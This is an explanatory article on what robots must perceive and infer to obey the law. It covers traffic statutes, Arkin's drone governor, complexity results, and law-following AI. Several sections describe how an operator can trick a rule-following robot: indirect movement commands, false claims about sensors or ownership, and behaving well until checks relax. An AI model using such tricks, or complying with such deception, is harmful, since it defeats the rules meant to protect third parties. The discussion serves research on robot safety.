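# What a robot must perceive and infer to obey the law

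## What the rule "obey the law" asks of a robot

Legal compliance in robotics is the problem of building machines whose actions stay within the law. Most of the research on it comes from AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, and from machine ethics, which attempts something similar for morals. These machines, such as self-driving cars, care robots and armed drones, act without a person choosing each movement, and they can do things that the law regulates when people do them. Henry Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), a case study of Dutch traffic rules, gives the examples of a care robot that spills coffee over somebody's tablet or fails to hand over medicine on time.

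A robot told to obey the law has to work out before it acts whether the act would be illegal. That usually depends on facts about its surroundings.

In Texas, for example, section 545.066 of the Transportation Code, *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, requires a driver coming from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped on the highway "to receive or discharge a student" and is operating its visual signal. The driver must then wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the car to go on, or the visual signal is turned off. A driver doesn't have to stop for a bus on a different roadway of a divided highway. FindLaw's copy of the statute defines roadways as separate if they are divided by a physical barrier, a strip that vehicles may not use, or a clearly marked section that impedes traffic, but not if they are divided only by a left-turn lane.

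Two cars can make the same movement past the same kind of bus, at the same speed, and only one of them breaks the law. If a concrete barrier divides the road, driving on is lawful. If there is a turn lane in the middle instead, the driver can be fined up to $1,250. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *DPS Highlights School Bus Safety Efforts* (2017) explains this rule to the public in a few sentences, but to follow it a driver has to establish that the vehicle is a school bus, that it has stopped on the highway, why it has stopped, whether its signal is on, what lies between the lanes, and whether the bus driver's raised hand was meant for this car. A camera can detect a flashing lamp but not the purpose of the stop, which is part of the rule.

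### From sensor data to action

A *norm* is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action when stated conditions hold. The Texas provision contains several norms, including an obligation to stop, a prohibition on moving off too early, and an exemption for separate roadways. A *legal condition* is a fact that must hold for a norm to apply, such as "the bus is showing its stop signals".

Some legal conditions are *institutional facts*, which hold because of human rules or agreements and which no sensor measures directly. Ownership is one such fact, and a robot needs to know it to follow even the simple rule in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* against knocking down a soda-can tower that does not belong to its operator. Authority is another. Dutch road users must follow the directions of authorised officials, and a robot that sees a uniform must still infer whether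 the person wearing it was appointed.

A *deontic rule-based agent* picks its actions by checking them against explicit obligations, prohibitions and permissions ("deontic" is the logicians' word for matters of duty). Its *rule reasoner* is the part that takes a description of the situation and returns whether an action is allowed. In the bus case the whole chain runs like this:

1. Cameras, radar and laser scanners produce pixels, distances and speeds.
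2. Perception software turns these into statements in the vocabulary of the law: there is a school bus ahead, it has stopped to let a child off, its signal is on, only a turn lane lies between it and the car.
3. The agent finds the norms whose legal conditions match that description, exceptions included.
4. The rule reasoner checks the proposed action, "drive on", against those norms and returns "forbidden".
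5. The control software brakes.

A car that has learned its behaviour from examples may have no separate component for reasoning about rules. To obey the law, it must still respond differently to a barrier and a turn lane, so the second step has to happen somewhere inside it.

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) gives a precise notation for how a robot's obligations depend on the facts. A state of the world is a list of variables, $\omega = \langle \omega_1, \dots, \omega_n \rangle$. The robot has values for only some of them, say the first $k$, and this partial list is $\theta$. The set of complete states that agree with $\theta$, all of which remain possible, is $\Omega_\theta$. The principles that constrain the robot, which include restrictions from legislation, apply to the actual $\omega$, regardless of what the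 robot knows. In the paper's example, a hospital robot serves three patients. It learns that a patient has called but not why, because patients who could state a priority might always claim the highest. The patient may need a glass of water or resuscitation, and the robot ought to act differently in each case, although it has the same information in both.

In the bus example, suppose a truck blocks the robot's view of the signal, so $\Omega_\theta$ contains one state in which the signal is on and another in which it is off. Driving past is an offence in the first state and may be lawful in the second. The robot could know every word of the statute and still not know which state it is in.

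Engineers have had working versions of the later steps for some time. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built one for an armed drone, in simulation, and called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Whenever the software proposes to fire, the governor collects statements about the situation, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone, is a group of soldiers, or is close to a cultural landmark. It then fetches the prohibitions in force from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, along with any orders to engage. The governor suppresses the shot if any prohibition matches the situation or if nothing obliges the drone to fire. Otherwise, it searches for a combination of weapon and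 release point that keeps the expected harm to bystanders and buildings within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target. If it finds none, it suppresses the shot. When a constraint blocks the shot, the governor also reports which one to the planning software.

In one test, the simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. They were inside the permitted zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might have harmed the people in the taxi.

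The rule that saved the mourners is simple. If the system has identified a target and the target is near a landmark, it must not fire. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing those two facts. Arkin's group assumed that perception systems would eventually establish such facts reliably, with a certainty score for each identification, and designed the governor to act on them. It is unclear what became of the system. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that only the US Defense Department could say whether it meant to use the design, since researchers hand in a project and hear little back.

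### How "obey the law" differs from a speed cap

Unlike "obey the law", the instruction "stay below 30 km/h" states the condition the robot must check. The robot measures its speed from its wheels and compares it with the limit, so it could comply with its cameras off.

The conditions of the rule "obey the law" are those of every law in force where the robot is. If the first norm mentions the facts in a set $F_1$, the second those in $F_2$, and so on up to $F_m$, then the robot may need any fact in $F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_m$. A parliament can enlarge this set by passing a new law, even if the robot itself stays the same.

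Prakken discusses several rules of Dutch traffic law. Drivers may not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession, and they must give way to people who move with difficulty. They may not park in a place meant for immediate loading or unloading. In a motorway traffic jam, they no longer have to keep to the right-hand lane. Even the speed limit can't be programmed once in advance. The car has to find the signs, because a temporary sign overrides a permanent one and the lowest limit applies where several conflict.

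Dutch traffic law is also a fairly easy case. The legislation is modest in volume, stable, and mostly concrete, and it depends very little on what the driver was thinking. Some rules, such as the general ban on causing danger on the road, still contain terms with open texture, meaning that their wording does not settle every case.

Some legal conditions are about perception. The Texas *Transportation Code* requires drivers to obey the signs and markings of a no-passing zone if these are "in place and clearly visible to an ordinarily observant person". Taken literally, this requires a robot to judge what such a person would have seen from the road, which may be more or less than its own sensors detected.

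A simple speed cap can even make a robot break the law. For safety, Google limited its self-driving cars to 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit. Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it, under a state rule against driving so slowly that it impedes the normal movement of traffic. In the view of the police, the car's speed was an offence because of the traffic behind it.

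### Courts judge past acts, robots their next one

Prakken contrasts the robot's task with that of a court. A court decides whether something that has already happened was legal, and much of the software that AI and law researchers have written to support lawyers does the same. The parties gather evidence and argue over it, and if a fact stays in doubt, rules about the burden of proof determine who loses. An autonomous system must decide whether its own next action is legal while it is running, and in many cases no human can check or override the result.

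Prakken finds a car's task easier in some ways than a court's. The car faces no opposing party, most of the situations it meets are routine, and it does not have to justify itself on the spot, since a log file that people can read later may be enough. He also writes that autonomous systems do not face evidential problems "in the legal sense", and a car indeed has no witnesses to examine and no burden of proof to discharge. But it still has to find the facts in a fraction of a second. Prakken cites a 2016 RAND Corporation policy guide for the view that making sense of sensor data is probably the hardest part of designing a fully autonomous car.

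A robot must also predict facts that do not exist yet. Dutch road users may enter a railway crossing if they can continue directly and clear it completely. A court can learn from the record whether a car got stuck on the rails, but the car must predict this before entering, from whatever it can see of the traffic on the far side. Dutch road users must also stop at a yellow light unless they are already so close that stopping is not reasonably possible.

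A court may still judge the act afterwards, and it need not do so by what the sensors recorded. When a motor vehicle injures a pedestrian or cyclist in the Netherlands, its owner is liable unless the owner can prove force majeure, an event outside anyone's control. The Dutch Supreme Court does not accept a technical defect as force majeure. In practice, courts almost never accept the defence where the driver saw the other person or should have seen them. "Should have seen" is a legal standard of perception, and it would presumably also apply to the owner of a driverless car that overlooked a cyclist.

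Prakken thinks a robot's behaviour in traffic should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", with the law as one consideration among several, because people break traffic law in ways that others accept. They drive slightly over the limit to keep pace with a line of cars, or change lanes where that is forbidden to get round a standing vehicle when nothing is coming. On this view, a robot could sometimes take an action it has judged illegal, but it would still have to perceive and infer enough to make that judgement. For example, a car that crosses a line because the road is clear must first establish that there is a line and that the road is clear.

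### The proposal for law-following AI

"Obey the law" has recently become a policy proposal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that designers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. By an AI agent, they mean software that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, equally well. They want the law to impose duties directly on such agents and, in the most sensitive settings, to require evidence that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. They worry most about government, where human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders but a workforce of merely loyal agents would not. They would start with central parts of constitutional and criminal law and with basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), rather than require obedience to every law, and they leave open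 whether an agent may sometimes run a legal risk.

Their confidence that this can work rests on AI's progress in legal reasoning. Earlier scholars tended to picture programmers translating statutes into code one rule at a time, but language models can read the statutes directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, but by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades.

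Both works give much less attention to knowing the facts. The 2025 article sets robotics aside as a distinct field with slower progress. This omission matters less for agents that work at a computer than it would for a car. In one of the article's scenarios, criminals tell an agent to find people with large cryptocurrency gains and extort them, and the order already contains most of what makes the act illegal. The research agenda includes the question of how an agent should decide whether an action would probably break the law, but the discussion concerns unclear law, where the agent could rely on its own reading or predict how a court would rule. The workshop proceedings come closest to the problem in a passage on autonomous weapons, which treats identifying proper targets as a high-stakes form of legal analysis. Much of that task is legal analysis, but the weapon must first determine whether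 the figure in the image is carrying a rifle or a shovel, which is a factual question.

O'Keefe and colleagues do mention perception in an analogy. They think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The example assumes that the knife can tell murder from cooking, surgery and self-defence. They also consider how a court might decide what an agent knew, and suggest as a possible rule that an agent "knows" any information it received as input while running. This is sensible for an agent that reads emails. Under the same rule, a car would count as knowing that the bus's lights were flashing as soon as the flashes reached its camera, even if its software never detected them in the image.

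## Why a correct rule reasoner is not enough

A robot whose rule reasoner never errs can still break its rules if the reasoner receives a false or incomplete description of the situation. Gordon Briggs of Tufts University made this argument in his 2012 paper *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He observed that the machine-ethics systems of the time assumed the robot would already have the relevant facts, such as whether a soldier was surrendering.

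To isolate the problem, Briggs chose a rule so simple that anyone could build a perfect reasoner for it. A robot must not knock down a tower of soda cans that its operator does not own. The robot is in a room with several towers in different colours. It knows who owns each colour and takes orders in English. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent, and all the others belong to the operator. The robot has no other rule that could conflict with this one, and the wording leaves little to dispute. If the robot knocks down the red tower, the fault must therefore lie in the facts that reached the reasoner. Briggs then imagines a series of robots and an operator who wants the red tower down.

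### Consequences the robot does not work out

The first robot, M1, accepts high-level orders such as "knock down the red tower" and simple movement commands such as "go straight" and "turn left". It refuses to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and says "go straight", and M1 drives into the tower. Its reasoner only had to decide whether going straight was allowed, and no rule forbids that. M1 cannot infer the consequences of its own acts. It may have detected the tower and identified its owner, but nothing in its program connects those facts with the movement of its wheels.

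Any robot that has to obey the law could fail in the same way, because laws tend to describe acts in human terms, such as damaging someone's property, while motors receive speeds and angles. Matthias Scheutz, who worked with Briggs at Tufts, gives everyday examples of orders that are harmless as worded but could cause harm in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American. Someone tells a robot car to back up while a dog is asleep in the driveway behind it, or tells a kitchen robot standing behind the cook to pick up a knife and walk forward.

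*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) compares several ethical principles that a planning program might apply. Under the deontological principle, the programmer gives each action $a$ a moral value $u(a)$ in advance, and a plan $\langle a_0, \dots, a_{n-1} \rangle$ is permissible if and only if $u(a_i) \geq 0$ for every action in it. M1 in effect applies this test. "Knock down the red tower" has a negative value and "go straight" has a value of zero, so going straight passes even if it knocks down the tower.

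Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan that ends with some bad fact true, such as the red tower being down, is permissible only if that fact would still have held whichever of the robot's actions were removed. Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would miss some harms. If a robot rights a fallen tower and then knocks it over again, the tower ends up down, as it would have if the robot had done nothing, but the second action still did damage. The test therefore has to cover every subset of the plan's actions, and a plan of $n$ actions has $2^n$ subsets.

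The obvious way to repair M1 is to add a rule that going straight will destroy a can tower directly ahead. Briggs finds cases that this rule misses. The red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower that the operator does own may topple into it. The programmer has to foresee far more cases if the robot can also move towers, throw things and repaint cans. Repainting looks especially awkward for a robot that identifies property by its colour. The operator can exploit any single gap between what the robot can physically cause and what it can deduce.

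### The frame problem

The *frame problem* is the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. Logicians first used the name for the narrower problem of how to state formally what an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with three robots in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, and Briggs modelled his own on them.

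The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the implications of an action before acting. Faced with the same wagon, R1D1 proves that pulling it out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn.

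The designers conclude that a robot must recognize irrelevant implications and ignore them. They build R2D1 to do this, and it sits outside the room, adding one implication after another to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off again. R2D1 saves no time because it has to derive and examine each implication before it can classify it as irrelevant.

M1 fails in the same way as R1, and each inference rule a programmer adds makes it more like R1D1. The robot misses consequences if it has few rules, but adding many may keep it from finishing its reasoning before it has to act. If every conclusion leads to ten more, six steps of inference produce about a million conclusions, nearly all of them about irrelevant things like the colour of the walls.

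Briggs gives the example of a robotic weapon that, while an enemy attacks, computes the millions of ways its operators might be misusing it. He fears that decision-makers would respond by leaving ethical controls out of their robots.

How hard the problem is depends heavily on what the robot can do. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) points out that "do not harm others" largely means avoiding collisions for a self-driving car, while a social robot in a classroom could cause harm in a potentially infinite number of ways and might not recognize most of them. He notes that the easiest way for a machine to obey such a rule might be to do nothing. Programmers no longer have to write down every everyday fact about toppling towers by hand, since language models have learned many of them from text.

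### How hard the computation can get

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a computer needs grows with the size of the problem. Theorists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an *NP-complete* problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For *coNP-complete* problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but nobody knows a method that quickly rules out all counterexamples in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

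Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, applies this theory to machines that are meant to act morally. He generously assumes that the machine can consult an oracle that instantly rates the outcome of any plan. If the machine has $n$ possible actions and may use each at most once, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to check. If the order of the actions also matters, the number grows roughly like $n!$. Four actions give 15 unordered or 64 ordered plans, while ten give 1,023 or 9,864,100. These figures apply to a machine that must find the best plan. A robot that needs only a lawful plan can stop at the first one it finds, which will often be much sooner.

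Real robots have no oracle and must predict the outcomes themselves. One standard tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others and how strongly. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and approximating them is also that hard in general. Planning when the robot can observe only part of the world is probably harder still. If the plan has no time limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance.

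The rule reasoner can need much less computation. According to Stenseke's survey, a program can check whether a logical formula holds in one fully described situation in time proportional to the size of the problem, even if the formula includes necessity and possibility. Some logics of obligation are computationally hard, and one is undecidable. But Guido Governatori and colleagues designed a tractable one for defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception or a higher-ranking rule defeats them. They kept it tractable by restricting what the rules can express. So Briggs's assumption of a correct reasoner is realistic for a restricted rule language, and much of the heavy computation goes into predicting what will happen.

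In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen study a problem closer to legal compliance, namely whether a business process obeys a set of obligations. They model a process as a loop-free flow chart of tasks. At some points the business chooses one of several branches, and at others it carries out all the branches in any order. Each task's label lists the facts that the task makes true or false. A *trace* is one complete run through the chart, together with the facts that hold after each task.

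An obligation comes into force when some condition holds and ends at a deadline. It may require something to happen by then, as when a restaurant guest who has ordered must pay before leaving. Or it may require something to stay true throughout, as when a person must hold valid credentials while accessing secure data. A process is fully compliant if every trace fulfils all the obligations, and partially compliant if at least one trace does. Deciding partial compliance is NP-complete, and deciding full compliance is coNP-complete.

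The proof that checking full compliance is hard needs only one obligation. For any logical formula $\varphi$ with variables $l_1, \dots, l_n$, we can build a process that offers, for each variable, a choice between a task that makes it true and a task that makes it false. A last task, "test", triggers an obligation that $\varphi$ be true. Each route through the process assigns a value to every variable, and together the routes cover all $2^n$ assignments. The process is therefore fully compliant exactly when $\varphi$ is true under every assignment, that is, when $\varphi$ is a tautology. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, so a compliance checker that was fast on every input could also recognise tautologies quickly. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) extends the result to a single obligation that is always in force, provided it is expressive enough.

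If the common belief about these problems is right, nobody can build a compliance checker that is exact, fast and able to handle every possible process. A designer has to give up one of the three, for instance by limiting what the rules can express or by accepting approximate answers. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which sounds stronger, but by "perfect" he means able to solve every instance of these problems exactly, a standard that no human driver meets either.

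The results concern the worst possible inputs, so they do not imply that ordinary cases are slow. *Algorithms for Basic Compliance Problems* (Colombo Tosatto, El Kharbili et al.) gives tractable procedures for obligations that apply to the whole process. *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori et al.) notes that real business processes are usually simple enough for a computer to try every possibility. It adds that systems with little computing power cannot count on this, and some small robots are presumably among them. Stenseke concedes that complexity theory offers little insight into a self-driving car's moral competence unless the analysis starts from that particular car's capacities.

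A moving robot also has a smaller task than a company certifying a process in advance, because it needs to check only what it is about to do. That is closer to checking one trace, and *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* describes a tractable procedure for that. But the robot knows which trace it is on only if it knows what everyone else will do, and a pedestrian who might step off the kerb adds another branch. The procedure also needs every task to be correctly labelled with its effects, and M1 failed because "go straight" had no such label.

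### An operator who lies

Briggs next supposes that the programmers have dealt with the "go straight" trick, and turns to what the robot should believe. Designers of dialogue systems usually assume that users are cooperative and say only what they believe to be true, which is reasonable for booking an airline ticket. GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", is built on the same assumption. It has no way to weigh what people say against what it perceives, so when the operator tells it that its sensor is malfunctioning and that the red tower is really green, it knocks the tower down.

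GI-2 can diagnose its own sensors, and it relies on them over anything a person says. When the operator says the red tower is green, GI-2 replies that its sensors are working and the operator must be mistaken. The operator then claims to have received the tower as a gift from its former owner just before the experiment. GI-2 accepts this and knocks the tower down. Its sensors cannot contradict the claim because ownership is an institutional fact, and it has no other source of information about ownership. To detect a false claim of this kind, GI-2 would have to judge whether the operator is telling the truth.

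A robot would be harder to fool if it treated its ownership records as final until the recorded owner confirmed a change. Some people who really had been given an object would have to wait, but the robot would break no rule by refusing to knock over cans that belong to its operator. Briggs does not consider this option. It works only where refusing is harmless, as with soda cans, and in traffic refusing is often harmful.

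His next robot, GI/PS-1 (the added letters stand for "paranoid skeptic"), believes everything a person tells it until that person orders something forbidden, and then it believes nothing they say. The dishonest operator gives up, and the designers show the robot to the public. But ordinary users forget which tower is which and order the wrong one destroyed. The robot then rejects everything they say, including any explanation of the mistake, and becomes useless to them. GI/PS-1 cannot distinguish a person who intends a violation from one who is confused, a distinction the law has long drawn when assigning guilt.

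To draw it, the robot would have to establish that the operator knows the rule, understands that the order will destroy a protected tower, and still wants it carried out. Briggs suggests that the robot could ask the operator. If the operator told it to go straight, it would reply that this would knock down the red tower, and an operator who had not realised this would apologise and withdraw the order.

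This works well with honest people, but others may lie, and Briggs admits that judging a person's trustworthiness from their own statements is not trivial. He offers no full solution, but mentions as a promising start work by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on patients who deceive doctors to obtain painkillers. In that work, the doctor forms hypotheses about the patient's state of mind, such as ignorance or ill intent, and tests them against what the patient says.

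Briggs shows that three simple policies about whom to believe all fail, even when the robot has only one rule to follow. However, nobody would sell a robot as naive as GI-1, and a thought experiment cannot show how often real operators would try such tricks.

### Robots that refuse orders

Some of these abilities later went into real machines. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe software that lets a robot turn down an order and explain why. They list five questions that a robot should be able to answer before it accepts an order to do X:

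1. Does it know how to do X?
2. Is it physically able to do X?
3. Can it do X right now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do X for this person?
5. Would doing X violate a norm?

For the last two questions the software uses a rule of inference:

$$\mathrm{obl}(\alpha, \varphi) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{per}(\alpha, \neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \mathrm{goal}(\alpha, \varphi)$$

The robot $\alpha$ adopts the goal $\varphi$ if it is obliged to pursue $\varphi$ and has no permission to refrain. Obligations come from roles. A supervisor's wish obliges the robot to pursue ordinary goals, but reserved goals require an administrator's wish. The robot has permission to refrain if the goal is unsafe, meaning that pursuing it might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

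In the main demonstration, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, sits down and stands up when told to. A person then orders it to walk forward, although there is nothing to stand on ahead. The robot does not yet have a belief that conflicts with the order, so it adopts the goal. The walking routine switches on the sonar, detects the missing support and stops. The robot says that it cannot walk forward because there is no support ahead, and it stores this fact.

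When the person repeats the order, the stored fact triggers the safety rule, and the robot refuses without starting the routine, saying, "But, it is unsafe." The person promises to catch the robot, and it agrees. When the person gives the order again, the robot walks forward.

Unlike M1, the Nao can infer the harm that a commanded movement might cause, because the programmers wrote a rule for this movement and this hazard, with room for exceptions. Its response to the promise, however, resembles GI-1's gullibility, because the published rules do not test whether the person is able or willing to catch a falling robot. This did not matter in the demonstration, but a dishonest person could make the same promise.

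Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes two further demonstrations that used obstacles. In one, a person orders the robot to walk into a wall that the person knows is not solid. GI-2's policy of always trusting its sensors would fail here, because the person has the right information. In the other, the robot rejects a command from somebody who does not have the required relationship to it. Ackerman stresses that a robot should give a reason when it refuses, because the person can then supply the missing information. This amounts to a working but very limited version of the clarifying dialogue that Briggs proposed in 2012.

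Briggs and Scheutz present the videos as proofs of concept. The robot had one norm, about safety, and none of its rules came from a statute. Programmers had handwritten the function that looks up why a goal was rejected and produces the explanation. Briggs and Scheutz planned two broader tests. In one, they would give the software many orders in many simulated situations, such as when the robot was busy or had broken arms, and ask online workers to rate its replies. In the other, people would command a Nao robot to find and knock down towers of soda cans.

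Scheutz writes that robots should never perform illegal actions and will need representations of laws to avoid them, but that his group's programs are a long way from handling his examples. In the hardest example, a child pretends to play catch with a robot in front of an open window, then ducks so that the ball flies out. To avoid being tricked, the robot has to know that a missed ball will go through the window and suspect that the child means to miss it. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), reviewing later research on robots' refusals, still describe the robots' side of these exchanges as "rudimentary rejection dialogues".

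### Arkin's override and guilt counter

Ronald Arkin designed the ethical governor for armed drones. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs credits him with much of the early work that brought robot ethics to public attention. Arkin expected the governor to be wrong sometimes and proposed two remedies.

One is a "responsibility adviser", which lets a human operator override the governor. The operator has to enter credentials, and the system records who gave the override for later review. Arkin intended it for cases where the governor misjudges whether an action is permissible. Briggs points out that an override would also help a robot stuck like R1D1, because a person could cut its deliberation short.

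This is a sensible remedy for a robot that wrongly refuses or takes too long, provided that the operator is honest and has more accurate information than the robot. In the soda-can room, the operator wants the violation and could use an override instead of making up a story about the sensor. The record might deter some people, but otherwise it would only help investigators after the tower had fallen. The override also would not have stopped M1 from knocking down the tower, because M1 found no violation in going straight and so had no reason to consult anyone.

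Arkin's other remedy is a counter that represents "guilt". It goes up when the robot learns or deduces that it has acted unethically, and the robot then becomes more cautious in proportion to the total. Briggs sees this as a simple substitute for full self-diagnosis, since the robot can tell that something is wrong but not which rule or inference failed. He suggests reading the number as a measure of the robot's confidence in its own ethical competence.

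Unlike extra inference rules, the counter requires almost no computation and works even if nobody has found the fault. But it starts to work only after the robot learns that it has committed a violation. M1 could not deduce the violation from having gone straight, so someone would have to tell it. If M1 believed everyone, as GI-1 does, a malicious operator could falsely accuse it until it became too cautious to be useful. The counter also does not identify the fault, so a robot with a bad colour sensor might become cautious about everything and still mistake red for green.

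Briggs proposes to extend the idea to the people who give the orders. The robot would keep a measure of trust in each operator and use more computing time to check for manipulation in orders from operators it trusted less. If it judged an operator partly to blame for a violation, its trust in that person would fall. The robot's limited computing time would then go to the orders that most need checking, and, unlike with GI/PS-1, one honest mistake would not have to end all cooperation. Briggs leaves open how to calculate the measure. A patient operator could also behave well until the robot had almost stopped checking their orders, and only then ask for the red tower.

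## Finding the applicable law and stating it in checkable form

Briggs gave his imaginary robots a single rule, already worded so that a program could check it. Real law comes as statutes, regulations and court decisions written for human readers. Before a rule reasoner can apply the law, a person or a program has to find the provisions that govern the situation and restate them as conditions that are definitely true or false. An error in this step can do as much damage as a faulty sensor, because the robot then checks the wrong condition even if it perceives its surroundings correctly.

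### What makes legal rules hard to follow

Ronald Arkin hoped that armed robots might one day obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Schieman (2024), of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems) that this is technically far harder than it sounds, because people barely notice the abilities they use when they follow a law. Schieman describes three difficulties, none of them specific to weapons.

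Laws are rules of very different kinds. Some are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, like a household rule to rinse your dish and put it in an empty dishwasher. Others are as abstract as "treat people with respect", which implies many more specific rules without listing them. Some rules oblige or forbid, while others only permit, as the rules of chess permit castling. Most laws are more abstract than a computer command and more concrete than a moral principle, so a programmer can't rely on a single template.

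The wording of a law also needs interpretation. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on the standard of reasonableness, this can restrict them severely or hardly at all. Schieman cites research suggesting that people judge what is reasonable by social norms and context. If those norms differ between communities, the same sentence may require different things in different places.

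The last difficulty, which Schieman calls the global reasoning problem, is that rules rarely apply one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". The US Army's field manual of 1956 interprets this as a ban on assassination and on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". A robot that searched the article for the word "assassination" would find nothing. In Schieman's other example, a Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent, but rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. To judge such a case, a robot would have to read the treaty together with the rules of engagement and the reasons behind both.

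Schieman considers the objection that commanders may care only whether a machine's actions comply with the law, and that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might comply without representing any law. Schieman has some sympathy with this, but replies that the machine would learn only something resembling the ban on targeting civilians, and that nobody could look inside it to see which rule it had learned. Schieman also doubts that trained networks can extend what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. That doubt is now less convincing, because the law exam results suggest that a language model can read a statute and apply it to new facts. Schieman's point about being unable to see which rule a machine has learned still applies to a car that learned to drive from recordings.

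### Which provisions apply to this scene

Some provisions clearly do not apply to an autonomous car. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and set aside, for example, a rule for powered wheelchairs and a rule against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. Other cases are less clear. The Code tells drivers to use all their mirrors effectively, and in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) ask whether a car with rear-facing sensors still needs mirrors. They also ask who inherits the driver's duty to keep children's seat belts fastened. They leave the legislator to decide whether the car should refuse to move or the duty should pass to an adult passenger.

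For the rules that remain, Collenette and colleagues give an exact test of when one applies. A situation $s$ consists of what the car believes, what it intends to do, and a context, which is either "standard" or "emergency". Each rule $r$ lists the beliefs, intentions and context it requires. The rule applies if and only if

$$\mathrm{beliefs}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{beliefs}(s), \quad \mathrm{intentions}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{intentions}(s), \quad \mathrm{context}(r) = \mathrm{context}(s).$$

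The program then returns the actions attached to every applicable rule, labelled "must" if the law requires them and "should" if they are only advice. Rule 226, on driving in fog, became two rules in the program. If visibility is seriously reduced, headlights must be on and fog lights should be on. If visibility is clear, fog lights must be off. But the printed Code only says that drivers *may* use fog lights when visibility is reduced. The translation turned a permission into advice, a small example of Schieman's point about different kinds of rule.

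The program takes the car's beliefs as given. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the Highway Code's rules on junctions and likewise assumed that all sensor readings were correct. This let both groups study the law in isolation, but they did not address the problem of incorrect information.

Having people read a traffic code is slow, and every country has its own code and keeps amending it. In their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) call encoding a whole traffic code arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset. They also describe an experimental system by Cai and colleagues in which a language model reads the law instead. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant law, and the model concludes that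 the car should stop.

Such a system is weakest at fetching the provisions that apply. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model can work out when a provision applies. They split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of scene. They also built a taxonomy of traffic scenes, including road layout, signs, roadworks, weather and other road users. Each of its 227 nodes supplies a tag, such as "T-intersection". Annotators tagged each provision, and the model had to reproduce their tags.

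*Recall* is the share of the correct tags that a method finds. *Precision* is the share of the method's tags that are correct. F1 combines the two into one score that is high only if both are high. Every method used the same small language model, Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Prompting, with step-by-step thinking | 0.939 | 0.230 | 0.348 |
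| Prompting, with added background knowledge | 0.947 | 0.192 | 0.305 |
| Fine-tuning on annotated provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
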